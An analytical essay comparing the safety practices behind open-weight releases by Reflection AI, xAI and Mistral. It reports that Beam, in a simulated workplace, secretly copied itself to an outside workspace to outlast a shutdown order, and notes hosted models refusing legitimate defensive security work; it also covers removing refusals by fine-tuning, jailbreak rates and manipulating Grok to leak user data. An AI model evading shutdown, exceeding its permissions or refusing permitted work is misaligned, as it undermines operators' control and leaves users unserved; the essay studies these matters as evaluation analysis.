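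Reflection also tried to measure whether Beam helps people without a scientific education plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. It gave Beam to ten such adults and Kimi K3 to another ten. Each had five hours to write a plan using only the assigned model, and an expert marked the plans against a list of 14 requirements. Nobody did any laboratory work. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

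Reflection concedes that the result isn't statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model offers material help to novices, which a trial of twenty people can't establish. One of the ten Kimi users got much further than anyone else, and a trial this small can't show whether that person was lucky or unusually able, or whether the model occasionally helps a great deal. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it can't measure how much either model adds to a search engine. It is still more than most labs have done for an open release, and Reflection published the figures that undermine its conclusion.

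The evidence on chemical weapons is more limited. Reflection's own evidence is one public multiple-choice test, on which Beam scored 62.4% and the thirteen models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection also says that outside evaluation supported the rating.

Beam attempted 50 hacking challenges from the security company Irregular without human help. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models compared, but failed the only expert one. This pattern is odd because most of the other models solved nearly all the easy challenges. Beam may have failed some easy challenges because it had trouble using its tools. Reflection ran it in its own agent software, Mirror, which it had not tuned for security work. The company says that better software could raise the scores materially but doubts that this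 would change the rating.

### A model that copied itself

The most striking result concerns loss of control, the danger that a model resists or evades the people operating it. Reflection used another AI system to simulate a workplace, including its tools and services, and gave Beam an ordinary task along with an opportunity to weaken some control over itself. It ran each of 16 scenarios 20 times. The system that simulated the workplace also graded the transcripts for violations.

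Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight in these runs. In one scenario, however, it discovered that its operators would shut it down permanently before it could finish its job. Without telling anyone, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so the copy could continue the work. It had usually acknowledged in its reasoning that this was not allowed.

Reflection reports a rate of 0.3 for this category of behaviour, unauthorised persistence, and says that all of it came from this one scenario out of three. If the three scenarios had similar numbers of valid runs, Beam did this in about nine out of ten runs of this scenario, so the average greatly understates how often it happened there.

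Reflection says that Beam was trying to complete its task and showed no wish to preserve itself, and that several rival models scored zero only because they failed to notice that the shutdown would interrupt them. Both points are fair, but a copy still running after a shutdown order is a problem for the operator whatever the reason. The framework lists self-replication and the removal of weights among the behaviours that can make a model "Critical" if they put it beyond the operator's control. Reflection therefore has to argue that Beam would not succeed against real controls, but these tests measured only whether it would try, and because the weights are open, each user decides what controls to apply.

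Reflection has begun a more realistic test with Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems run businesses. Beam manages a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Its spending is capped, and a human must approve bank transfers. The experiment was still under way when the technical report appeared, so it could not have informed the release.

A lab that only wanted to reassure people would have had good reason to leave out the copying scenario, so publishing it is better evidence of care than the "Limited" rating that follows it.

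### Refusals, and the test that is missing

Reflection's safety training mostly taught Beam when to refuse. The company trained a separate version of the model on safety, then combined it with the main version by training a single model to imitate both. On Reflection's own test suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, Beam refused or safely redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open models the company compared. It answered 81.5% of the suite's harmless requests on similarly sensitive subjects. It refused only 2.3% of a large sample of everyday requests, about the same as its rivals.

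Beam had an advantage on this suite because Reflection had rewarded it in training with a judge that used similar rules. On a biology test that SecureBio designed, Beam refused 64.6% of the requests it should have refused. That placed it second of thirteen models, and ten of the others refused 35.9% or less. But Beam still gave substantive answers to more than a third of the dangerous requests, even though nobody had tampered with it.

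Beam did worse when it had tools and a malicious user pressed it over a long exchange. It went along with the harmful objective in 14.5% of such cases, compared with 7.0% for Kimi K3 and 4.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. So Reflection's claim to lead on refusals holds for conversation, but several Chinese models do better when they can use tools.

Outsiders can now check figures like these using the index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks. Refusal scores describe only the unaltered model, though.

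Reflection's own evaluations behind the four ratings have the same limit. They include no copy of Beam fine-tuned to comply, and no such test appears in the headings of the technical report's safety chapter. The chapter does describe much outside work, including attacks on the model by the security company Gray Swan, a public contest with rewards for finding faults, an assessment by Irregular, and external red-teaming. This work is useful, but it mostly looks for faults in the model as Reflection built it.

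The omission matters more for some tests than others. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and excluding those refusals raises its score by only about two points, so an altered copy would probably score similarly on the knowledge tests. The omission could matter more in the trial with novices, because the participants depended entirely on Beam's willingness to help with a plan for making a pandemic virus. Reflection doesn't report how often Beam refused them. In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, refusals hid much of what the model could do on questions about biological threats, and they could also explain Beam's low scores in the novice trial.

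The company could reply that Kimi K3's refusals can also be removed, and that Kimi K3 scored about ten points above Beam on two of the four knowledge tests and within two points of it on the others, so Beam without its refusals would add little. That is quite likely true, but it is a prediction that Reflection had the weights, staff and computing power to test. Fine-tuning a copy to comply takes far less computing power than four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 graphics processors.

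### Laser: one capability behind checks

In November 2026 Reflection took a different approach with Laser, a penetration testing tool that it offers only through a Trusted Access Program. Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* describes how security teams can use Laser to have AI agents attack the teams' own systems, report weaknesses and verify them. The program admits verified organisations for defensive use and sets constraints to limit safety and legal risks.

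Vetting makes sense here because whether these actions are a service or a crime depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to them. The request doesn't reliably show which it is, so the provider has to know who is asking, which it can't when the weights are downloadable.

The checks protect less if Laser runs on the public version of Beam, because Reflection is then guarding only the surrounding software: the instructions, the tools and the way the agents divide up the work. A skilled attacker could build a rough equivalent around the downloaded weights. In that case, the cyber rating should rest on a test of Beam inside Laser, since Reflection has shown that it can build specialised security software but tested Beam in Mirror, which it had not adapted for this purpose.

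If Laser instead depends on a model with further training in hacking, the programme would be much better evidence of care. Reflection would be withholding weights it thinks too risky to publish, even though this conflicts with its commercial identity as an open lab.

In either case, even a less careful company would have reasons to check its customers. No company wants to have supplied a tool that burglars used on a bank, and large customers expect some control over who else has it. Laser does show that Reflection doesn't dismiss every restriction as "security through obscurity." In practice, the company holds that general models can be public but some dangerous uses need a gatekeeper, which is closer to the closed labs' position than its slogans would lead one to expect.

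### Customers as a rival explanation

Reflection AI would have good commercial reasons to publish weights even if it had no views on safety. It offers businesses models that they can customise and run on their own infrastructure without depending on a single supplier, and it offers the public sector "full control over governance, security, and long-term operation". Customers need the weights to get these benefits. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company already had deals with several US government agencies when it announced the model.

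Before Beam, a buyer who wanted strong open weights would often have ended up with a Chinese model. Marshall notes that many American companies were already adopting Chinese models because they cost less. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) points out that Beam is an alternative for Western companies and governments that can't or won't use them. Being American and open are both selling points in that market, but a lab could have both even if it were careless.

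The order of events fits this explanation. Openness was missing from the investor's account in March 2025 and central by October, and Antonoglou attributed the change to the need for a better base model. The safety argument may still be sincere, since people can come to believe in a strategy that also helps their business. But the release is poor evidence about safety because the business plan already required it. The evaluations are better evidence because the plan required them less.

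Customers might eventually demand more of them. A government agency that runs Beam on its own computers becomes responsible for filters and logs, so it has an interest in knowing how the model behaves without them. The government was not asking for this information on the public's behalf, however. According to FutureSearch, the White House had decided in August to exempt open-weight models from its security reviews.

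Reflection may also change owners after making these promises. FutureSearch cites an October report that Nvidia, already an investor, was in talks to increase its stake or buy the company outright. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, so it would have a commercial reason to keep releasing weights that doesn't depend on safety test results.

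## xAI: publishing old Grok models and keeping new ones closed

Reflection published the weights of Beam eleven days after announcing it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, offers its newest models only from its own servers and publishes weights later, if at all. That delay could work as a safety measure, because a year-old model rarely gives anyone an ability they can't get elsewhere. It also prevents outsiders from examining the model xAI is currently selling.

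| Model | First public version | Release of the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | xAI Community License |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Due around February 2026, apparently still to come in December 2026 | None yet |

### Two releases and a missed date

xAI put the weights and code of Grok-1 online on 17 March 2024 as a 318-gigabyte download. The model has 314 billion parameters and uses a quarter of them for each token. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, estimated that it needed about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. He also noted how little xAI disclosed about the training data, which it described only as a large amount of text.

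Grok-1 was a base model, meaning that xAI had only pretrained it to continue text. It had no refusal training, so there were no safeguards to remove. Outsiders could also learn little from it about the Grok chatbot on X, Musk's social network, because xAI had shaped the chatbot's behaviour in later training that it did not publish.

Grok 2 had already been trained to hold conversations when xAI released it. Musk announced it in August 2025 as Grok 2.5 and, according to People Matters' *Elon Musk releases Grok 2.5 openly, Grok 3 slated for 2026*, called it "our best model last year". xAI's download page on Hugging Face is titled *Grok 2*. The files total about 500 gigabytes, and xAI's instructions call for eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released earlier in August, needs only one graphics processor.

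Musk said in the same announcement that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026, when the six months were up, someone on X asked him whether the release was still planned, and he answered "Yes", TechBriefly reported. Users were still asking where the model was that summer, judging by *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a Daily News digest of a Reddit discussion. xAI appears not to have published the weights by early December 2026, ten months after the original date.

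xAI had a plausible commercial reason not to publish Grok 3. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a three-trillion-parameter model. If he meant the same pretrained model, publishing Grok 3 would have given competitors most of the work behind Grok 4, which xAI was still selling. That reason is weaker now that xAI has moved its newest models to a different, smaller family.

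### What the Grok 2 licence allows

For Grok 2, xAI replaced Apache 2.0 with its own xAI Community License. The version dated 4 November came more than two months after the weights (xAI, 2025). Anyone may use, change and redistribute the model for research and other non-commercial purposes. Commercial users and their affiliates must also follow the guardrails in xAI's Acceptable Use Policy, which require them to obey the law, not to harm people or property, to "respect guardrails" and not to mislead. Users may fine-tune Grok 2, but nobody may use the model or its outputs to train another large language model.

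Musk called the release "open source". The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) lists the licence as one the Open Source Initiative does not recognise, and reports finding no training data, training code or paper.

xAI can revoke the legal right to use Grok 2's files, but it cannot switch off downloaded copies as it could a hosted model. If it revoked that right, a university or a bank would probably delete its copies, as required. Someone who uses Grok 2 to write malware is already breaking the terms and has no reason to start obeying them. The clause could even reduce scrutiny, since a research group planning a two-year study has to consider that it might lose the right to use the model halfway through.

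The licence also leaves safety testers unsure what they may do. It permits modification for research but binds every user to the Acceptable Use Policy, and a cautious university lawyer might doubt that a copy with its safeguards removed for a worst-case test "respects guardrails". Casper and colleagues had complained about legal terms that get in the way of good-faith testing, and this wording could do the same even if xAI never intended it.

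The licence also makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures", such as filters and human supervision, which is realistic for a downloaded model. But xAI supplies no filter with the weights, no recommended system prompt, and no test results showing what a filter needs to catch. A company that wants to build a customer service assistant on Grok 2 has to find the model's faults itself, although xAI had already run the model as a public product.

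One clause forbids training other models on Grok 2's outputs, which contradicts a later clause stating that the agreement places no restrictions on any use of outputs. xAI evidently did not review the text very carefully. The restriction it spelled out in most detail protects xAI from competitors.

### The documents for hosted models

xAI does write safety reports. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out at the time, and then published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August. Grok 2's weights appeared within days of that card. The page that accompanied them explains how to download the files, start a server and ask the model its name. It reports no safety tests.

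On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises detailed model cards for "each of our frontier models". Grok 2 was no longer a frontier model when xAI released its weights, so xAI may not have broken this promise. But on that reading, the promise covers xAI's closed models and not the ones it releases openly, whose users depend most on documentation.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), both for hosted models, show what a card for Grok 2 could have contained.

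| What xAI reports | Grok 2 (weights) | Grok 4 Fast (hosted) | Grok 4.20 (hosted) | What someone with only the weights would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | Nothing | 0% | 0% | Refusal training, which users can remove |
| The same requests with a jailbreak by the user | Nothing | 0% | 1–2% | Refusal training, which users can remove |
| Harmful tasks attempted with tools (AgentHarm) | Nothing | 8% | 30% | Refusal training, which users can remove |
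| Input filters | Nothing | Biological and chemical weapons, self-harm, child sexual abuse material | Restricted biology and chemistry | No filter |
| Virology Capabilities Test, safeguards off | Nothing | 54.5% | 54% | The full ability |

The refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast look nearly perfect, but they depend on a fixed system prompt that xAI puts before every conversation, containing its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. The company reports that the model refused far more harmful requests with the policy in the prompt, and that the warning greatly reduced the success of attacks. Anyone running the weights could leave the prompt out. The zeros in the table therefore apply to xAI's hosted service, and a downloaded copy run without the prompt would do worse even before any fine-tuning.

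Grok 4.20 has a related weakness. In a simulated audit, xAI gave the model system prompts that encouraged misuse, and it cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI says this is a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts more closely. The company can place its own instructions ahead of a customer's on its servers, but not on a downloaded copy.

The same problem would arise if xAI applied its frontier safety framework to open weights. xAI (2025) requires a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment. Filters help to keep the rate down on a hosted model. If xAI published Grok 3, only refusal training would keep the rate down, and a user could undo that training. The framework also lists encryption of the weights as a protection against theft, so the company evidently thinks its current weights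 are worth guarding.

The results of the dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, apply to downloaded weights as much as to the model xAI serves to customers, because xAI switched its safeguards off for these tests. Its card for Grok 4, published days before Grok 2's weights, already covered dangerous capabilities, and several of the tests are public. Running them on Grok 2 would have taken little effort, though it would still have been less thorough than OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

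xAI mentions filtering Grok 4 Fast's training data in a single sentence, which gives no amounts and no measure of the effect.

### Does the delay make a release safer?

Waiting a year reduces the marginal risk. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the gap was roughly similar in 2025, a year-old model was well behind what people could already download. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* made the same point at the time, naming Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leading open models. Grok 2 probably gave malicious users almost nothing new. That makes the missing tests less serious than for a leading model, though xAI left outsiders to work this out.

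The same reasoning makes it hard to justify holding back Grok 3 on safety grounds. Grok 3 dates from February 2025, and by August 2026 Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, was competing with xAI's best model. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's new trading name, SpaceXAI, reports that Kimi K3 solves 69% of the programming tasks on the DeepSWE test and Grok 4.6 solves 67%. Grok 4.6 leads on several other tests, but an attacker would be unlikely to choose the much older Grok 3 over Kimi K3.

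The open-weight GLM-5.2 also appears to be about as capable as Grok 4 in biology, as far as scores from different testers can be compared. xAI reports 55% for Grok 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Reflection measured 56.4% for GLM-5.2. If xAI is holding Grok 3 back out of caution, it must be worried about something other than the model's general ability.

A delay also gives a lab time to see how people use a model and what goes wrong. xAI argues that it finds risks faster because Grok is on X, where the company can watch public conversations and respond quickly. Reflection had no comparable experience when it published Beam, which only selected users had tried. However, xAI had been observing Grok 2 inside its own products, with its own instructions and whatever filters it used at the time. That experience is less useful for predicting how a copy will behave when its refusals have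 been removed and the person using it knows that nobody is watching. When xAI released the weights, it published none of what it had learned.

The delay in publishing Grok's weights hurts people who want to know about the version the public is using now. Grok 2 has about 270 billion parameters, while Grok 4.6 belongs to what SpaceXAI calls a "1.5T-scale" family. Grok 4.6 was also trained extensively on long tasks with tools and on the work of people using Cursor, a code editor. LLMBase's *SpaceXAI AI Models* already lists a successor, Grok 4.7, as the flagship. A researcher who tested whether Grok 2 lies under pressure would learn very little about these later models.

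xAI has been more open about one part of its live service. It publishes the system prompts for its consumer products on the code-sharing site GitHub, so people can read the instructions Grok receives. This record has had gaps, however. In his collected notes on the company, Willison (2026), in *13 posts tagged "xai"*, observes that the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were missing from the published history. With the weights of Grok 3, the model involved, outsiders could run it with and without those lines and see whether the explanation holds up. Grok 2's weights are no use for this.

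Publishing Grok 2 also put little revenue at risk, because xAI was already selling Grok 4 by August 2025 and the licence barred competitors from training their own models on Grok 2. The release is therefore weaker evidence of care than its size suggests, even without considering whether xAI tested the model.

### How many people looked

Publishing weights makes a lab more accountable only if somebody examines them. Hugging Face counted 7,813 downloads of Grok 2 in one month, compared with more than three million for gpt-oss-120b. Users had shared seven fine-tuned versions of Grok 2, one merge with another model and ten compressed copies. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered the model, although 92 people had requested it. A researcher without eight suitable processors therefore has to rent them and set up the model, which is a lot of work for one that few people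 still use.

These figures are weak evidence about scrutiny. A good laboratory needs to download a model only once, automated systems can inflate the totals, and people who fine-tune a model don't have to share the result. xAI's GitHub listing showed about 50,500 stars for Grok-1 in October 2025, but a star is only a bookmark, and many people were probably just curious about Musk's new company. Still, the almost 400-fold difference between Grok 2 and gpt-oss-120b is too large for counting problems to explain. Grok 2's low numbers also suggest that few people are misusing it, so its release has probably done little harm or good.

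Outsiders can find some faults without access to a model's weights, and the lab's response to their reports then matters. In December 2024 Willison shared a security researcher's account of ways to manipulate the hosted Grok and make it leak users' information. The researcher had reported the problems privately and answered xAI's questions for weeks, but xAI closed every report as "Informational".

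### Musk's complaint about closed labs

Musk has criticised his competitors for not being open. At the end of February 2024 he sued OpenAI, which he had helped to found, accusing it among other things of withholding technology it had promised to share. xAI published Grok-1 less than three weeks later. At that point xAI was more open than OpenAI, which had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2, and Grok-1's licence allowed almost any use.

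In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, a new model under Apache 2.0, together with a worst-case test and a list of outside advice it had rejected. Later that month, xAI published a 2024 model on narrower terms and without a safety report. OpenAI, which Musk had sued, did better that month if labs are judged by how much they let the public see and use.

Musk has also warned for years that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which is a reason to keep powerful models closed. Publishing last year's model is a sensible compromise between the two positions. The public gets a useful model after other open models have overtaken it, and the most capable systems stay behind filters. But the compromise requires a lab to keep to its schedule and check each model before releasing it. xAI missed its date for Grok 3 and did not show that it had checked Grok 2.

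### Grok Build: openness after a complaint

xAI can publish things quickly when it wants to. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its coding agent for the command line, could upload the entire directory in which they ran it to the company's cloud storage. One user reported losing control of passwords, login keys, documents and photos this way. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, describes what followed. xAI disabled the uploads, and Musk promised to delete everything that users had sent. On 15 July the company published the program's code, about 845,000 lines, under Apache 2.0. Musk also pledged to open the entire codebase of X, according to Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*.

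The name has since become confusing. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) uses it for the product formerly called Cursor.

Willison saw the code release as an attempt to win back trust. It did let an outsider inspect the product, as advocates of openness predict. Within hours he had found the remains of the upload feature and seen that a key function now returned a fixed error message. Program code is much easier to check than weights, because a programmer can read what each part does. The released code was also the current version of a product in daily use, whereas Grok 2 was a model xAI had already replaced.

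xAI published the code as a single commit, without the record of earlier changes, so nobody could trace who had added the uploads or when. Users who install a ready-made copy also have to trust that xAI built it from the published code. The code also couldn't show whether xAI would delete the files that people had already uploaded to its storage, so users had only Musk's word that it would.

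## Mistral: open models from a lab ranked last on safety

xAI publishes a model's weights only after it has a better model to sell. Mistral put the weights of its strongest model, Mistral Large 4, online on 29 October 2026, 23 days after the first public preview. Someone who takes open weights as a sign of care would expect Mistral to beat xAI in a comparison of safety practice. But when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies in July, xAI came seventh and Mistral came last.

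### From open to closed and back

Mistral was founded by Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). They released their first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under Apache 2.0. In the model card, Mistral warned that the chat version had no moderation mechanisms and said it hoped to work with the community on guardrails. So Mistral was frank about the missing safeguards but released the model without them.

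Mistral then began to keep its best models for paying customers. It released the first Mistral Large in February 2024 only as a hosted service. *Mistral Large*, a summary on the training site DAIR.AI Academy, describes the model as a flagship that ranked second to GPT-4 among models available through an API. Mistral published the weights of Large 2 that July, but only for research and other non-commercial use. Medium 3, released in May 2025, was again available only from Mistral and its partners.

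In December 2025 the company went back to giving away its flagship, with Large 3.

| Model | Released | Weights | Licence | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Public | Apache 2.0 | Small text model with 7 billion parameters |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed | None | Presented as second only to GPT-4 among hosted models |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Public | Apache 2.0 | 675 billion parameters, 41 billion active; reads text and images |
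| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Public | Modified MIT | General model that takes in up to 256,000 tokens at once |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Public | Adapted MIT, with a limit on selling hosting | About a trillion parameters; level with the best open models on coding |

Commercial interest explains this sequence more simply than caution does. Mistral charged for its best model in 2024, and by 2026 it had found another way to earn money from open ones. According to the Financial Times' *Europe’s AI champion Mistral vulnerable to Russian disinformation, study finds*, demand is growing among European businesses and governments for "sovereign" alternatives to American technology companies, and Mistral expects more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Customers who want independence from suppliers have a reason to want the weights. Caution is a weaker explanation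 because the model Mistral kept closed in 2024 was far less capable than the one it gives away now. Mistral could answer that the first Large would have stood out among the open models of its day, so publishing it would have carried more marginal risk.

In late November 2026, ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks the company's documentation, listed Large 3, Medium 3.5 and Small 4 as active models. Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and merges Mistral's formerly separate models for chat, reasoning and programming.

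Mistral is more open about its models' weights than about how it makes them. NVIDIA's model card for the copy of Large 3 it hosts, *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the training and testing data as "undisclosed". The European Open Source AI Index welcomed Large 3 as a strong European model that helps organisations keep their data local, but judged it "lightweight on openness".

### What Mistral tested before publishing Large 4

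Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October through its API and promised the weights by the end of the month. It said that, in the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were red-teaming a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This was a short staged release, and testing that version was a good choice because refusals would have hidden some of what the model could do.

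The arrangement had two weaknesses. Mistral announced the release date before the testers finished, as Reflection did with Beam, and it kept training the model. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, from 28% to 41%. (Beam scores 3% on this test, though it scored 80.1 on the much easier version 2.1.) Unless Mistral kept giving the testers newer versions, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the public received. The gain also shows how much a few weeks of training can add, and other well-funded groups can now continue that training themselves. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises, so outsiders can't ask them what they found.

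The safety result in Mistral's release announcement is that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, averaged over the relevant prompts from three public test sets. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. Mistral also says that the model does legitimate defensive work without unnecessary refusals. But the 96.6% figure describes only the unaltered model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, reported the day after the release that a detailed technical report was still to follow, so people could download the model before Mistral had published its full account.

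The case for a worst-case test is stronger here than it was for Beam, because Large 4 is among the best open models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it is one point ahead of GLM-5.3 and 20 ahead of Kimi K3. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But on Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and patching software flaws, Large 4 scores 51%, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. Its lower score helps the safety case, since attackers could already download two models that do better on this index.

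Mistral also changed its licence. Cornelißen explains that Large 4 is free to use unless you sell model hosting. Like Meta's conditions for Muse Spark Open, the restriction protects the company's revenue but doesn't screen users for bad intentions.

### The reasons Mistral gives

Stock's main argument for open weights is that customers can't lose access to them. "Business continuity", he told Nolan, is the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare, who fear losing a closed model overnight. That happened in June 2026, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks. Once weights are public, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access".

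Mistral announced in May 2026 that it would retire the hosted Medium 3 on 31 August, which gave customers about three months to move to another model. A company running a downloaded copy of Large 3 can keep using it even if Mistral retires the hosted version.

A bank benefits from using a model that its provider can't cut off, but the provider can't cut off criminals either. Mistral is selling models without the safeguard of being able to revoke access, which is a reasonable purchase for most of its customers.

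Mistral also argues that closed models may refuse to help defend software from hackers, because defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one test of this kind because they decline the task. Nolan describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Open models therefore help defenders in ways that hosted ones sometimes don't, but the case doesn't settle whether defenders gain more than attackers, who also prefer models that don't refuse.

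Mistral also appeals to outside scrutiny. In a statement printed in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" and called open, independently scrutinised models the check on that power. A few months later, Stock undercut this argument by questioning whether companies could trust Chinese open models, because their makers could have adjusted them to leak secrets from a customer's systems. But anyone can download and study those models too. If outsiders can find hidden behaviour by studying public weights, the Chinese models should be safe to check and use. If they can't, customers have to trust the maker, whether that is Mistral or DeepSeek. Mistral's answer is that it trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, but that is a claim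 about who made the model and would apply equally if the weights were closed.

Mistral told Axios that because its models are open-weight, enterprises decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". This makes sense for many harms, since a hospital knows better than Mistral what a medical assistant should refuse to discuss, and a children's publisher needs different rules from a law firm. It doesn't work for the worst harms, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can deploy the model too and will build in no controls. The hospital also can't find out whether a model gives dangerous help to strangers who have downloaded it elsewhere. Only the developer can test for that before the weights are public.

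In September 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, accused leading AI companies of using the safety debate to cover up their own negligence, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026). His rivals have had real failures, including the breach at Hugging Face, but those failures don't justify Mistral publishing less about its own tests.

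### Filters as a separate product

Mistral does offer tools to the deployers it makes responsible for safety. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA* describes Shieldstral, an open model that checks other models' output. Developers write its rules in ordinary language, so a bank can add a rule against investment advice without training a new filter.

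Such a filter can make a noticeable difference for a company that installs it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests chat models for hazards such as child sexual exploitation, hate and help with weapons. In *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation*, which reports results from the French-language version of that test, MLCommons graded the model and filter together as "Very Good", the second-highest of five grades.

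### How the Future of Life Institute grades labs

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition of its index is the fourth, and the first to include Mistral. Its staff gathered facts about nine companies under 37 headings, which it calls indicators, in six areas or domains:

- Risk assessment: tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check them.
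- Current harms: scores on public safety benchmarks, protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarks, privacy, incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks: how a company says it will identify, measure and treat severe risks.
- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
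- Information sharing: published system prompts, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying.

The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards rather than against each other. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

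| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
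| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

Of the five new labs, only xAI and Mistral are in the index. xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and criticised it for Grok's reported mass production of sexual images of minors. It still ranked above Mistral because it had published a framework and some tests of dangerous capabilities, for which the reviewers gave it low marks instead of none.

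### Why Mistral came last

The reviewers found little or nothing to assess in Mistral's testing for dangerous capabilities. The company had published no safety framework or whistleblower policy, though the reviewers knew of no retaliation against whistleblowers. They judged Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about severe risks from advanced AI, and its models did much worse than most on the safety benchmarks. The institute advised Mistral to publish a framework, engage seriously with existential risk and improve its benchmark scores.

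Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to the survey (eNCA, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*). Mistral told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, and complained to Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts.

Much of the failing grade comes from missing documents. The institute concedes that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that does more than it discloses. Not answering the survey also hurt Mistral's grade in two ways, because answering it is itself one of the 37 indicators and the answers would have supplied evidence for others. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, which measures agreement with the institute's views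 more than safety practice. Axios notes that the panel includes several people with strong concerns about advanced AI.

Missing documents still count against Mistral, because its customers want reassurance, which would give a careful lab a commercial reason to publish its results. But missing documents should count for less than bad published results would.

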